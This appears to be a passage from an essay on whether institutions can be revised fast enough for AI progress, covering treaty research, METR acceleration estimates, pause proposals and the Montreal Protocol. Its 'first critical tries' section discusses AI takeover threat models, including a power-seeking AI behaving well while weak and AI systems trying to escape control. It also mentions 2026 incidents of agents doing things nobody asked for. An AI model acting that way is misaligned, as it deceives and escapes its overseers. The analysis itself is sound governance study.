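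The review tested four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement (penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included a plan to compare treaties by enforcement, so the team did not choose this comparison after seeing the results.

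But the finding is based on very few treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the evidence for enforcement comes from just two environmental treaties. The review included no security treaty with an enforcement mechanism, so it cannot show whether enforcement would help one. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. GATT was among the best performers, even though a losing government could veto a ruling against it.

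Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to have larger effects. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiators weaken a text as they try to satisfy more governments. By contrast, organisations with many members live longer. The two samples are different, but together they suggest that an institution may last partly because it demands little from its members. Judging institutions by survival alone could therefore lead people to copy weak ones.

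The studies also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification, and no effect when they measured from its entry into force. This fits poorly with the idea that treaties become effective through years of correction. But the review did not record which treaties members had revised, so it cannot compare revised treaties with unrevised ones.

### Institutions that worked early

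The technical unions of the nineteenth century are the best candidates for early success. The International Telecommunication Union (founded in 1865 for telegraphs), the Universal Postal Union (1874) and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (1875) survived both world wars and still exist.

All three institutions built on earlier arrangements. European states had formed regional telegraph unions in the 1850s, postal services had worked under treaties between pairs of countries, and France had used the metric system for decades. These arrangements had mostly worked but covered too few countries. The founders extended them to more members, which is a much safer way to learn than waiting for a disaster. The institutions still needed revision later. The telegraph union, for example, now also coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits.

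Likewise, of the two oldest national constitutions still in force, the American one replaced a constitution that had clearly failed, while the Norwegian one did not. Under the Articles of Confederation, the national government could not raise taxes or remove barriers to trade between the states, and the founders abandoned the Articles instead of amending them. The Norwegian assembly of 1814 wrote its constitution in a hurry, with the country promised to Sweden and Swedish troops on their way back from the war against Napoleon. But it had foreign constitutions to learn from, and it revised the text within months to allow a union with Sweden.

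### Does revision make institutions last?

Norway has since made 316 amendments, in 67 different years. Ginsburg and Melton think this flexibility is perhaps the main reason the constitution has survived. Amendments gradually extended the vote from property owners and officials to all adults, and turned a monarchy limited by a constitution into a parliamentary system. Without them, Norwegians would probably have demanded a new constitution eventually.

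But amendments were rare in the early years and became regular only after 1850, when the constitution was already 36 years old. Older institutions have had more time to accumulate revisions, so having many revisions does not show that revision helped them survive. The same problem applies to membership. The organisations that survived the First World War had 18 members on average in 1914, and those still operating in 2015 had 125, so their size is partly a result of their survival.

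Elkins and colleagues avoid much of this problem by looking at the amendment procedure, which a constitution has from its first day, instead of the number of amendments. They cannot rule out a third factor that makes constitutions both easier to amend and longer-lasting. Politicians who trust one another may accept a low threshold for amendments and may also be less likely to overthrow the constitution. One possible sign of such a factor is that detailed constitutions lasted slightly longer, although the researchers had expected them to adapt badly and end sooner. Ginsburg and Melton think this is partly because people who can agree on details already trust one another.

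Failure is common, but it usually leads to another short-lived constitution or to no formal successor, and some of the oldest institutions did not need a failed predecessor. The claim that durable institutions succeed through repeated failure is therefore only partly true. The ability to revise probably helps an institution survive changes its founders could not foresee. How much it helps is unknown, because nobody can assign amendment rules to countries at random, and the countries that revise well might have kept their institutions anyway.

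## Does rapid AI progress remove the time for revision?

Norway had lived under its constitution for 36 years before it began to amend it regularly. A fast AI transition might be over in less than a third of that time. Many people who work on AI governance therefore doubt that governments can rely on slow correction. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People make coordinating institutions work mainly by revising them after failures.
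2. Each revision cycle takes years, and often decades.
3. AI will speed up technological change much more than it speeds up human deliberation.
4. Some failures during such a period would be irrecoverable or would end in lock-in.
5. Therefore the first attempt has to work.

The record of constitutions and international organisations only partly supports the first premise, since some of the oldest institutions had no failed predecessor. The second premise holds mainly for changes that need ratification or everyone's consent. Other changes can be quick, as when GATT's members replaced their chairman's rulings with working parties within months.

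Speed and irrecoverable failure are different dangers. Suppose a city needs seven years to rewrite its building code, and fires become ten times as frequent. The code would always be out of date and many people would die, but the council could keep improving it. If a single fire could destroy the whole city, the council would need a good code before that fire, even if it had a century to write one. The argument is strongest where both dangers are present, because the fire that destroys the city may then come before enough smaller fires have exposed the flaws in the code.

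### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a detailed case for the premise about speed. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as it did the year before, so the effective number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to the world's total research effort while AI does only a small share of research. But if AI ever does as much research as all human researchers together, and keeps growing at that rate, the total would rise about thirteenfold in the following year.

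MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a hundred years of technological development could then take less than ten. They expect the speed-up to be uneven because researchers can advance mathematics and computer science largely by reasoning and simulation, while drug development and particle physics depend on slow or expensive experiments.

To show what such a decade might be like, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" replays the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Governments found the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union within eight months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.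 His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster, because people would also think, argue and vote ten times as fast. The problem arises when only technology speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest another version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The League's Council would still have six months to report on a dispute, but its members would have only about 18 normal days' worth of waking hours.

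MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people in such a world would find it harder to make good decisions, and that institutions could no longer learn by trial and error over human lifetimes. They do not argue that such a world would be worse overall.

### What happens to a revision cycle

The amount of technological change between revisions of a rule is the length of the revision cycle multiplied by the speed of change. At ten times the ordinary speed, a 3-year cycle spans 30 years' worth of change and a 25-year cycle spans 250. The table also includes a 6-year cycle, which is slightly longer than GATT's members took to replace their 1989 procedure.

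| Length of cycle | Change during one cycle, at tenfold speed | Full cycles in a century's worth of change, at ordinary speed | Full cycles in a century's worth of change, at tenfold speed | Cycle length needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years' worth | 33 | 3 | About 16 weeks |
| 6 years | 60 years' worth | 16 | 1 | About 7 months |
| 25 years | 250 years' worth | 4 | 0 | 2.5 years |

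The figure of 250 assumes that tenfold speed lasts for 25 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine it lasting about ten years, so a 25-year cycle that began with the transition would still have 15 years left when the transition ended. Governments would have gone through a century's worth of change under the rules they had at the start.

The calculation also doesn't account for the fact that technological change affects some rules more than others. A century of progress in medicine would hardly affect a treaty on postal charges, but a treaty on AI would be affected more, because AI is the technology that would be changing fastest.

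### When error teaches and when it does not

Bostrom thinks people learned to cope with danger by trial and error, through repeated disasters such as epidemics, earthquakes and wars. These were terrible, but humanity recovered from all of them and could prepare better for the next. Nobody has had any practice with a disaster that ends the species. Bostrom's earliest man-made example of such a risk is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which some people had worried might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but they could not safely find that out by exploding a bomb.

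In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticized the opposite mistake, refusing to try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. People often discover what is dangerous by trying things, so a society that forbids error also stops learning about the dangers it already lives with. For example, a city that refuses to install a new kind of sprinkler until somebody proves that it never fails will keep losing buildings to fires that the sprinklers could have put out. Wildavsky put more faith in resilience, the ability to recover from harm that nobody predicted.

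His case for trial and error depends on most errors being small, since he valued it as a way to avoid or reduce large dangers by accepting small ones. Bostrom's objection covers only disasters from which humanity could not recover. They could therefore agree that governments should experiment with rules on, say, labelling AI-generated pictures, and that nobody should run experiments that risk human extinction. The difficult cases, which include much of AI governance, are those in which nobody knows beforehand how much harm a mistake could do.

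Foresight is an unreliable substitute for experience in such cases. Bostrom points out that people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway. Holding out for a complete solution can also leave people without a partial one. After governments failed to agree on the Baruch Plan, they gained little experience of international inspection in the decade before the International Atomic Energy Agency began work. Stalin might have refused a milder plan too, but Wildavsky's point still applies, because inspectors had no working system whose mistakes they could learn from.

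### First critical tries

AI alignment researchers call this kind of attempt a "first critical try". In the usual version, developers at some point build a system that could disempower humanity if it chose to. From then on, people's safety depends on what the system chooses, and they will not get another chance if it chooses badly.

A critical try need not be very risky. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water assumes that nobody has poisoned it. They might not live to learn from a mistake, but they are almost certainly right. People can also often prepare for a critical try by learning from smaller failures. For example, developers might catch a weak AI system trying to escape their control and work out why it did so. NASA landed astronauts on the Moon at the first attempt, after rehearsing almost all the other steps on earlier flights.

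Early trials of an institution help only if they resemble the situations it will face later. An AI system that wants power has a reason to behave well while it is too weak to take it, so its good behaviour may be poor evidence of what it would do once it was stronger. Governments can behave the same way. The League of Nations defused several crises in the 1920s, but none showed what a great power would do when it badly wanted a neighbour's territory. A government might admit AI inspectors while its own systems are mediocre, then expel them when it is about to gain a decisive lead.

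The comparison has limits, because when an institution fails, other defences may still prevent the catastrophe. The failure becomes irrecoverable only if those defences fail too. Safeguards did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, but deterrence has so far helped to stop it from using one.

People can therefore lower the stakes as well as improve the rules. In alignment, this means trying to ensure that no single AI system could take over without help from others. It is harder to guard against many systems seizing power within a short time of each other, whether or not they coordinate, because people may be relying on some of them to restrain the rest. If the attempts come months or years apart, people have time to deal with one before the next. For human rivals, MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly propose spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic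 countries, and making advanced AI available to many parties. Governments can tolerate mistakes in a treaty if nobody can gain a permanent advantage from one breach.

A rule therefore has to work at the first attempt only if its failure would leave nothing else to prevent an irrecoverable outcome, and most rules do not meet that condition. But people may not recognise a critical test until it is over, and passing one does not rule out a harder one later.

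### How fast is AI moving?

The most direct evidence of accelerating technology concerns AI research at one company, and it suggests a factor of about two. Nobody has measured a tenfold acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. On a scale that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

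Outsiders cannot check all of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

At twice the ordinary speed, a 3-year revision cycle would span only 6 years' worth of AI progress, which sounds manageable. But the researchers themselves may have sped up far more than their results. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Better models come partly from better methods and partly from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is:

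rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Labour must then rise by two to three squared, or about four- to ninefold. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the increase is now around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold. Cotra compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. If this is roughly right, the people building AI already work at about ten times their old speed, while the officials who might regulate them mostly do not.

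*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's measurements of public models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and that the update found some abilities still improving exponentially. If the original pace held for a 3-year revision cycle, the time horizon would double nine times, roughly a 500-fold increase. A time horizon of one hour at the start of the cycle would grow to about three months' work by the end.

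There are good reasons not to take that extrapolation literally. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend itself looks more secure. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. However, plausible errors in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

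Benchmarks may also overstate what the models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's.

Models are weaker at judgement too. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness may delay the full automation of research. But revising a treaty also takes a great deal of judgement, so AI that is excellent at code and mediocre at judgement would speed up technology more than politics.

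Despite these weaknesses, AI seems to have sped up research at Anthropic more than many close observers expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

Automating AI research would not guarantee ever-faster progress. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that automation will come soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. Researchers have doubled their pace without running out of computing power for experiments, but they could run short later.

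Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them. If that is true in general, regulators have more time than they might infer from benchmarks, because hospitals, courts and companies will adapt slowly.

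Slow adoption is reassuring about harms that spread as people adopt AI, but much less so about harms that start inside a developer. Thieves can steal a model, or its developer can lose control of it, before it is released. The rules for AI companies' internal research may therefore need to be revised much more often than the rules for AI in medicine. Kapoor and colleagues also want serious reforms, so they do not treat slow adoption as a reason to leave institutions as they are.

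### Would a crisis bring agreement?

Governments sometimes act quickly after a near-disaster. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended in October 1962. By June 1963 the American and Soviet governments had agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Perhaps a serious but survivable AI accident would lead governments to agree on AI measures as quickly.

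At tenfold speed, those ten months would span about eight years of technological change, but they are still far shorter than most revision cycles. The negotiators had also been discussing a test ban since 1958, and they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The crisis gave governments a reason to finish a treaty that was already partly negotiated.

A useful crisis would have to frighten governments without destroying them, and they would have to agree about its cause. The AI incidents of 2026 do not seem to have been serious enough to change what governments did. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, describes many incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for. By late September OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July, apparently in response, but governments had mostly debated, drafted and waited.

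A larger accident might push governments to act, but nobody can control how large it is. Governments might also learn too narrow a lesson from it, as the League of Nations' founders did when they designed a treaty to prevent another crisis like that of 1914. That mistake is more likely when technology changes fast, because the next crisis will have less in common with the last one.

### Could AI speed up the institutions?

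If AI can make researchers several times as productive, it might do the same for diplomats. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to build and test AI tools now for advice, negotiation and collective decision-making, so that officials are used to them when a transition begins.

How much such tools would help depends on which part of the cycle is slow. Suppose officials take two years to diagnose a failure and draft a new rule, and governments then take four years to argue, vote and ratify. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the cycle falls from 6 years to 4.2. To shorten the whole cycle tenfold, governments would also have to argue, vote and ratify ten times faster. Cotra similarly estimates that a tenfold increase in research labour at Anthropic produced only about a twofold increase in progress.

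In most historical cases, drafting was the quick part. Governments wrote the UN Charter in less than a year once they were ready to accept a stronger organisation. A better text from an AI adviser could not have made the permanent members of the Security Council give up their vetoes, and a government that wanted to delay would have its own AI adviser to help it do so.

AI might make more difference where distrust is the obstacle. The Soviet government resisted inspections in 1946 partly because they would have revealed targets for American bombers. If an AI system could confirm that a data centre was following the rules and reveal nothing else, rivals might accept checks they would refuse from human inspectors. But somebody would first have to build the system, and the rivals would have to trust it.

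Governments could go further and let AI systems negotiate and adopt new rules without human approval. This would shorten the revision cycle, but it would also hand the power of revision to those systems, which may be the hardest decision to reverse.

Timing also limits what AI can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of the challenges to arrive before anyone has superintelligent AI that reliably does what people want. They also think some agreements will be possible only before then. Rival governments might agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

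### Slowing development to gain time

Developers could slow AI progress if institutions cannot adapt faster. Amodei has argued in an essay that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He published a sequel on 30 November 2026, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic is delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" for such a close race.

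Anthropic is delaying one training run, but its other research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will have very little effect on the pace of AI. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although the group suspects this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

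The two assessments are compatible, because six weeks may be a large sacrifice for a company in a close race and still make almost no difference to when the world gets dangerous AI. Amodei says that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, so giving governments more time was not its main aim. Six weeks of work on alignment and security may still be worth having.

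Amodei also proposes a waiting period, during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to develop later ones. He suggests starting with 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14. Lifland estimates the effects of a waiting period on two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on the arrival of superintelligence.

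| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. But if they are even roughly right, a 60-day wait would give time for only about a ninth of a 3-year revision cycle.

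Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which no company or country could manage alone. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American slowdown of several years would let China overtake unless China slowed down too. Lifland would like the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

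The proposal is partly circular, because governments need time to build a coordinating institution but would need such an institution to get the time. The 1,386 employees who have so far signed *Pacing the Frontier* say the world lacks both the technical and the governance tools to slow down deliberately. Even with those tools, extra years would help only if governments used the time to try out rules and find the flaws. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but warn against preserving the status quo for its own sake.

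A small agreement might start to break the circle if it bought enough time to negotiate a larger one. As a first attempt, it would probably have mistakes in it, which is a reason to try it early. Lifland sees some value in Anthropic's 14-day wait just as practice. If companies find a way around such a rule now, they lose a few weeks and learn how to write a better one. They may not get the chance to rewrite it if they discover the same loophole after AI has taken over the research.

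## The Montreal Protocol: a treaty designed to be revised

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members tightened the main limits twice within five years of it taking effect, without a war or the collapse of a predecessor to force them. The drafters had expected new science to make their first targets outdated, so they included a procedure for changing them.

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where strong sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, release bromine, which also destroys ozone.

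### A weak first target

De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2013), in *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*, describe how quickly Americans reacted when scientists warned about CFCs in the 1970s. Sales of aerosol cans had been growing by 25 per cent a year, but in 1975 they fell by 25 per cent. The US government soon banned CFCs as aerosol propellants, then spent a decade failing to persuade most other governments to do the same. The British producer ICI suspected that its American competitors already had substitutes and wanted a ban to gain an advantage. In fact, the American company DuPont had stopped developing substitutes in 1981 because it saw no profit in them.

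By the mid-1980s scientists had found an ozone "hole" over Antarctica. A review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that even 3 per cent annual growth in CFC output would probably cause dangerous damage. American producers had come to accept some global limit, and the US government could credibly threaten to restrict trade in CFCs on its own. In 1985 governments had signed a convention in Vienna that promised research and cooperation but set no limits. The Montreal Protocol, agreed in September 1987, added limits and took effect on 1 January 1989.

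The first limits were modest. Industrial countries had to hold their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 per cent from mid-1998. Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, they would have continued to accumulate even after the last cut. World consumption kept rising at first, reaching 1.3 million tonnes in 1989, according to the environmental site PlenaMata.

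### How members tighten a limit

An adjustment clause is a treaty provision that lets members tighten existing obligations by vote, without new ratification. The Montreal Protocol's clause is in Article 2, and the consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), sets out the steps. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Members may then propose new limits, and the secretariat must circulate each proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

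Members first try to reach a consensus. If they cannot, they vote, and a proposal needs two-thirds of all votes, including a majority among the developing countries voting and a majority among the others voting. The new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice goes out, unless the decision sets another date.

The original rule also required two-thirds of the votes, but the countries in favour had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave most of the power to rich countries, which used a lot of CFCs. Members replaced this test in the London Amendment of 1990, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. Developed and developing countries can now each block a decision as a group, but no single country can block one alone.

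Members have adopted every adjustment by consensus, without using the vote. The possibility of a vote probably still affects the bargaining, because a government that objects alone knows the others can outvote it. In the World Trade Organization, by contrast, one objection is enough to stop a decision.

The clause covers only chemicals that the treaty already lists. Adding a chemical requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. Members used both procedures at the London meeting, and the amendment took longer. The tighter limits they agreed on 29 June 1990 took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added more CFCs and two solvents, took effect in August 1992.

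Members have needed amendments partly because some of their solutions caused new problems. Many companies replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which still damage ozone, but less, and later with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Members listed HCFCs for phase-out in 1992 and agreed to cut HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which the United States did not ratify until 2022. By 2018, members had adjusted limits at seven meetings and amended the treaty at five. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (Zaelke, 2026) presents the protocol and the Kigali Amendment as evidence that governments can act quickly against some climate pollutants.

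### One chemical from freeze to ban

CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam, was one of the first five CFCs on the list. The table gives the limits for industrial countries as a share of each country's 1986 use.

| Version | Took effect | Limits on CFC-11 | Time until the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original protocol, 1987 | January 1989 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | 2 years 2 months |
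| London adjustment, 1990 | March 1991 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 2 years 6 months |
| Copenhagen adjustment, 1992 | September 1993 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | Still the limit |

The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that the Copenhagen adjustment bound all members. The adjustment replaced a plan to halve consumption by 1995 with a plan to end it by 1996. Each revision cycle lasted a little over two years, compared with almost 26 years between comprehensive nuclear safeguards and the Additional Protocol.

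Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person could delay their cuts by ten years, and had to stop using CFC-11 by 2010. Rich countries could keep making some for them in the meantime, up to a limit that fell in steps from 2003 and reached zero in 2010.

A good procedure is only part of the reason for this speed. In 1988, scientists reported that ozone was already thinning outside the Antarctic, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. DuPont now expected to sell substitutes, so it had less reason to resist a ban. The adjustment clause allowed governments to act on these changes within months, but it could not have caused them.

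The drafters also ensured that the limits would become stricter if members did nothing. The original clause, which *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018) reproduces, applied the 50 per cent cut automatically. Members could cancel it only by a two-thirds vote of countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of consumption. At the WTO, by contrast, the old rules stayed in force when trade ministers missed their review deadlines.

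### Exemptions, expert committees and money

A ban can do harm if nobody has a substitute. Members may therefore permit production for uses they agree are "essential", and for years they exempted CFCs in asthma inhalers. A government that wants an exemption applies to the technology panel. The panel's specialist committees, which cover fields such as solvents, refrigeration and fire-fighting, judge whether a substitute is feasible. If they refuse, they must explain why and advise the applicant how to manage without the chemical.

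These committees did much of the practical work. Their formal members come from regulators, standard-setters and companies that use the chemicals, not from producers, who might want to protect their sales. De Búrca and colleagues recount how the solvents committee learned that AT&T and a small company had found a harmless way to clean circuit boards with terpenes, which the large CFC producers had ignored. On a visit to Germany, experts saw a machine that soldered in a sealed chamber with little oxygen, so the parts hardly needed cleaning. Companies agreed to buy it and exchanged reports on improvements. The halons committee found that the fire-fighting industry could cut emissions substantially by testing its equipment without releasing the gas.

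Few people had planned for this. The secretariat employed only six to eight programme officers and mainly circulated information, although Abram and Antonia Chayes, legal scholars and leading supporters of the protocol, had thought a regime that had to keep adapting would need a strong central staff.

Poorer countries could not afford to rebuild factories and replace equipment, so in 1990 members created a Multilateral Fund to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of complying. Richer countries have since contributed more than $4 billion, and both groups have a veto on the fund's executive committee. At first the fund approved projects one at a time, but during the 1990s it began to require each recipient to set up a national ozone office and write a plan for each industry concerned. Recipients often revised these plans after the first projects, so the fund had its own revision cycles, which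 required no change to the treaty.

### The unexpected emissions of CFC-11

By 2010 nobody was supposed to be making CFC-11 except for a few permitted purposes, and its concentration in the air should have fallen a little faster each year. In May 2018 scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the decline had slowed since about 2012. They calculated that emissions in 2014–2016 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than the average for 2002–2012. Old refrigerators and foam could not easily account for the rise, so somebody was probably making new CFC-11.

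Within weeks, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published interviews with Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise, and the scientists expected only a small delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

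The episode counts both for and against the protocol. Members' reports had shown nothing wrong, and the violation went on for about six years before scientists announced it. But the scientists could find it without anyone's permission, because the gas spreads around the world and monitoring stations can measure it. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq had no comparable signal that they could measure from a distance.

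It also tested one of the designers' assumptions. According to de Búrca and colleagues, many designers thought countries would break the rules because they misunderstood them or lacked the means to comply, and seldom out of self-interest. The foam makers knew about the ban and ignored it to save money. Technical help would not have stopped them, but police and inspectors apparently did. The stations could locate sources in only some parts of the world, so much of the increase remained untraced.

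### Experimentalist governance

The Montreal Protocol has become a leading example for a theory of how to make rules under uncertainty. The protocol is one of many designs that plan for revision, an approach many writers call adaptive governance. Sabel and Zeitlin (2012), in *Experimentalist governance*, start from situations in which officials cannot know the right goals or methods in advance and must discover them as they work. Their examples include child welfare, air-traffic safety and data privacy in the United States and the European Union.

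Verdun (2012), in *Experimentalist governance in the European Union*, summarises their method in four steps:

1. The parties agree on common goals.
2. Lower-level bodies propose their own ways to meet them.
3. These bodies report on how well they have done.
4. Everyone periodically reconsiders the procedure.

A school system could work this way. A ministry sets a goal for reading, each district chooses its own teaching method, and the districts publish results that others can compare. A district with poor results has to explain them to its peers and may adopt a method that worked elsewhere. After a few years, the ministry and the districts may find that the goal itself was wrong, for example because pupils can pass the reading test without understanding much.

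De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel apply the idea to world politics. They require wide participation from the start, including companies and campaign groups as well as governments, and review of each party's results by other experts or officials. In a shorter article, *Global Experimentalist Governance* (2014), they describe how the Montreal Protocol meets each requirement. Its members agreed that the ozone layer was in danger but not on how great the danger was or whether substitutes were feasible. National ozone offices and industry working groups tried out solutions, the panels and the fund monitored them, and members revised the limits.

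The political scientist David Victor joined Charles Sabel to apply the theory to climate change in *Fixing the Climate*. They treat the ozone regime as one of the great successes of experimentalism and the Paris Agreement as at best an umbrella for local experiments. In their account, governments set strict but adjustable standards under the protocol, and companies that wanted to stay in business had to look for ways to meet them. In a conventional treaty, diplomats look instead for the minimum that every country will accept.

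Battistoni, in *We need political not technological innovation*, finds their reliance on this one case worrying, and the ozone problem was much easier than climate change. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and several of them could profit from the substitutes, whereas fossil fuels run most of the world economy. But the ozone problem did not look easy at the time. Observers had expected solvents and halons to be among the hardest uses to replace, but the committees found solutions that the big producers had missed.

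### Penalty defaults

Companies and governments may have little reason to share what they know or to try anything new. The theory therefore gives an important role to the penalty default, an outcome that takes effect if talks fail and is so unattractive to all parties that it drives them to cooperate. The default need not be a good rule. Suppose two neighbours cannot agree on who may use a shared driveway, and a court will close it to both unless they settle within a month. The judge knows less about their needs than they do, but the threat of closure gives them a reason to reach an agreement.

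De Búrca and colleagues show this with the protection of dolphins in the eastern Pacific. Tuna there swim beneath herds of dolphins, and fishing crews used to surround both with their nets. An international commission offered to put observers on boats from 1976, but few foreign crews took part until 1984, when the United States began requiring countries that exported tuna to it to show that they regulated their fleets. As observers joined more boats, the estimate of dolphins killed by non-American boats rose from 40,000 to 112,000 between 1985 and 1986. The observers also learned which practices killed the most dolphins, such as setting nets at sundown.

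Many crews still did not change their methods until Congress threatened a stricter embargo in 1988. The threat sharply increased attendance at the commission's training seminars, where crews learned how to release dolphins from a net. In 1992 the fishing countries agreed to reduce dolphin deaths to under 5,000 a year by 1999, and they complied although the agreement was not legally binding.

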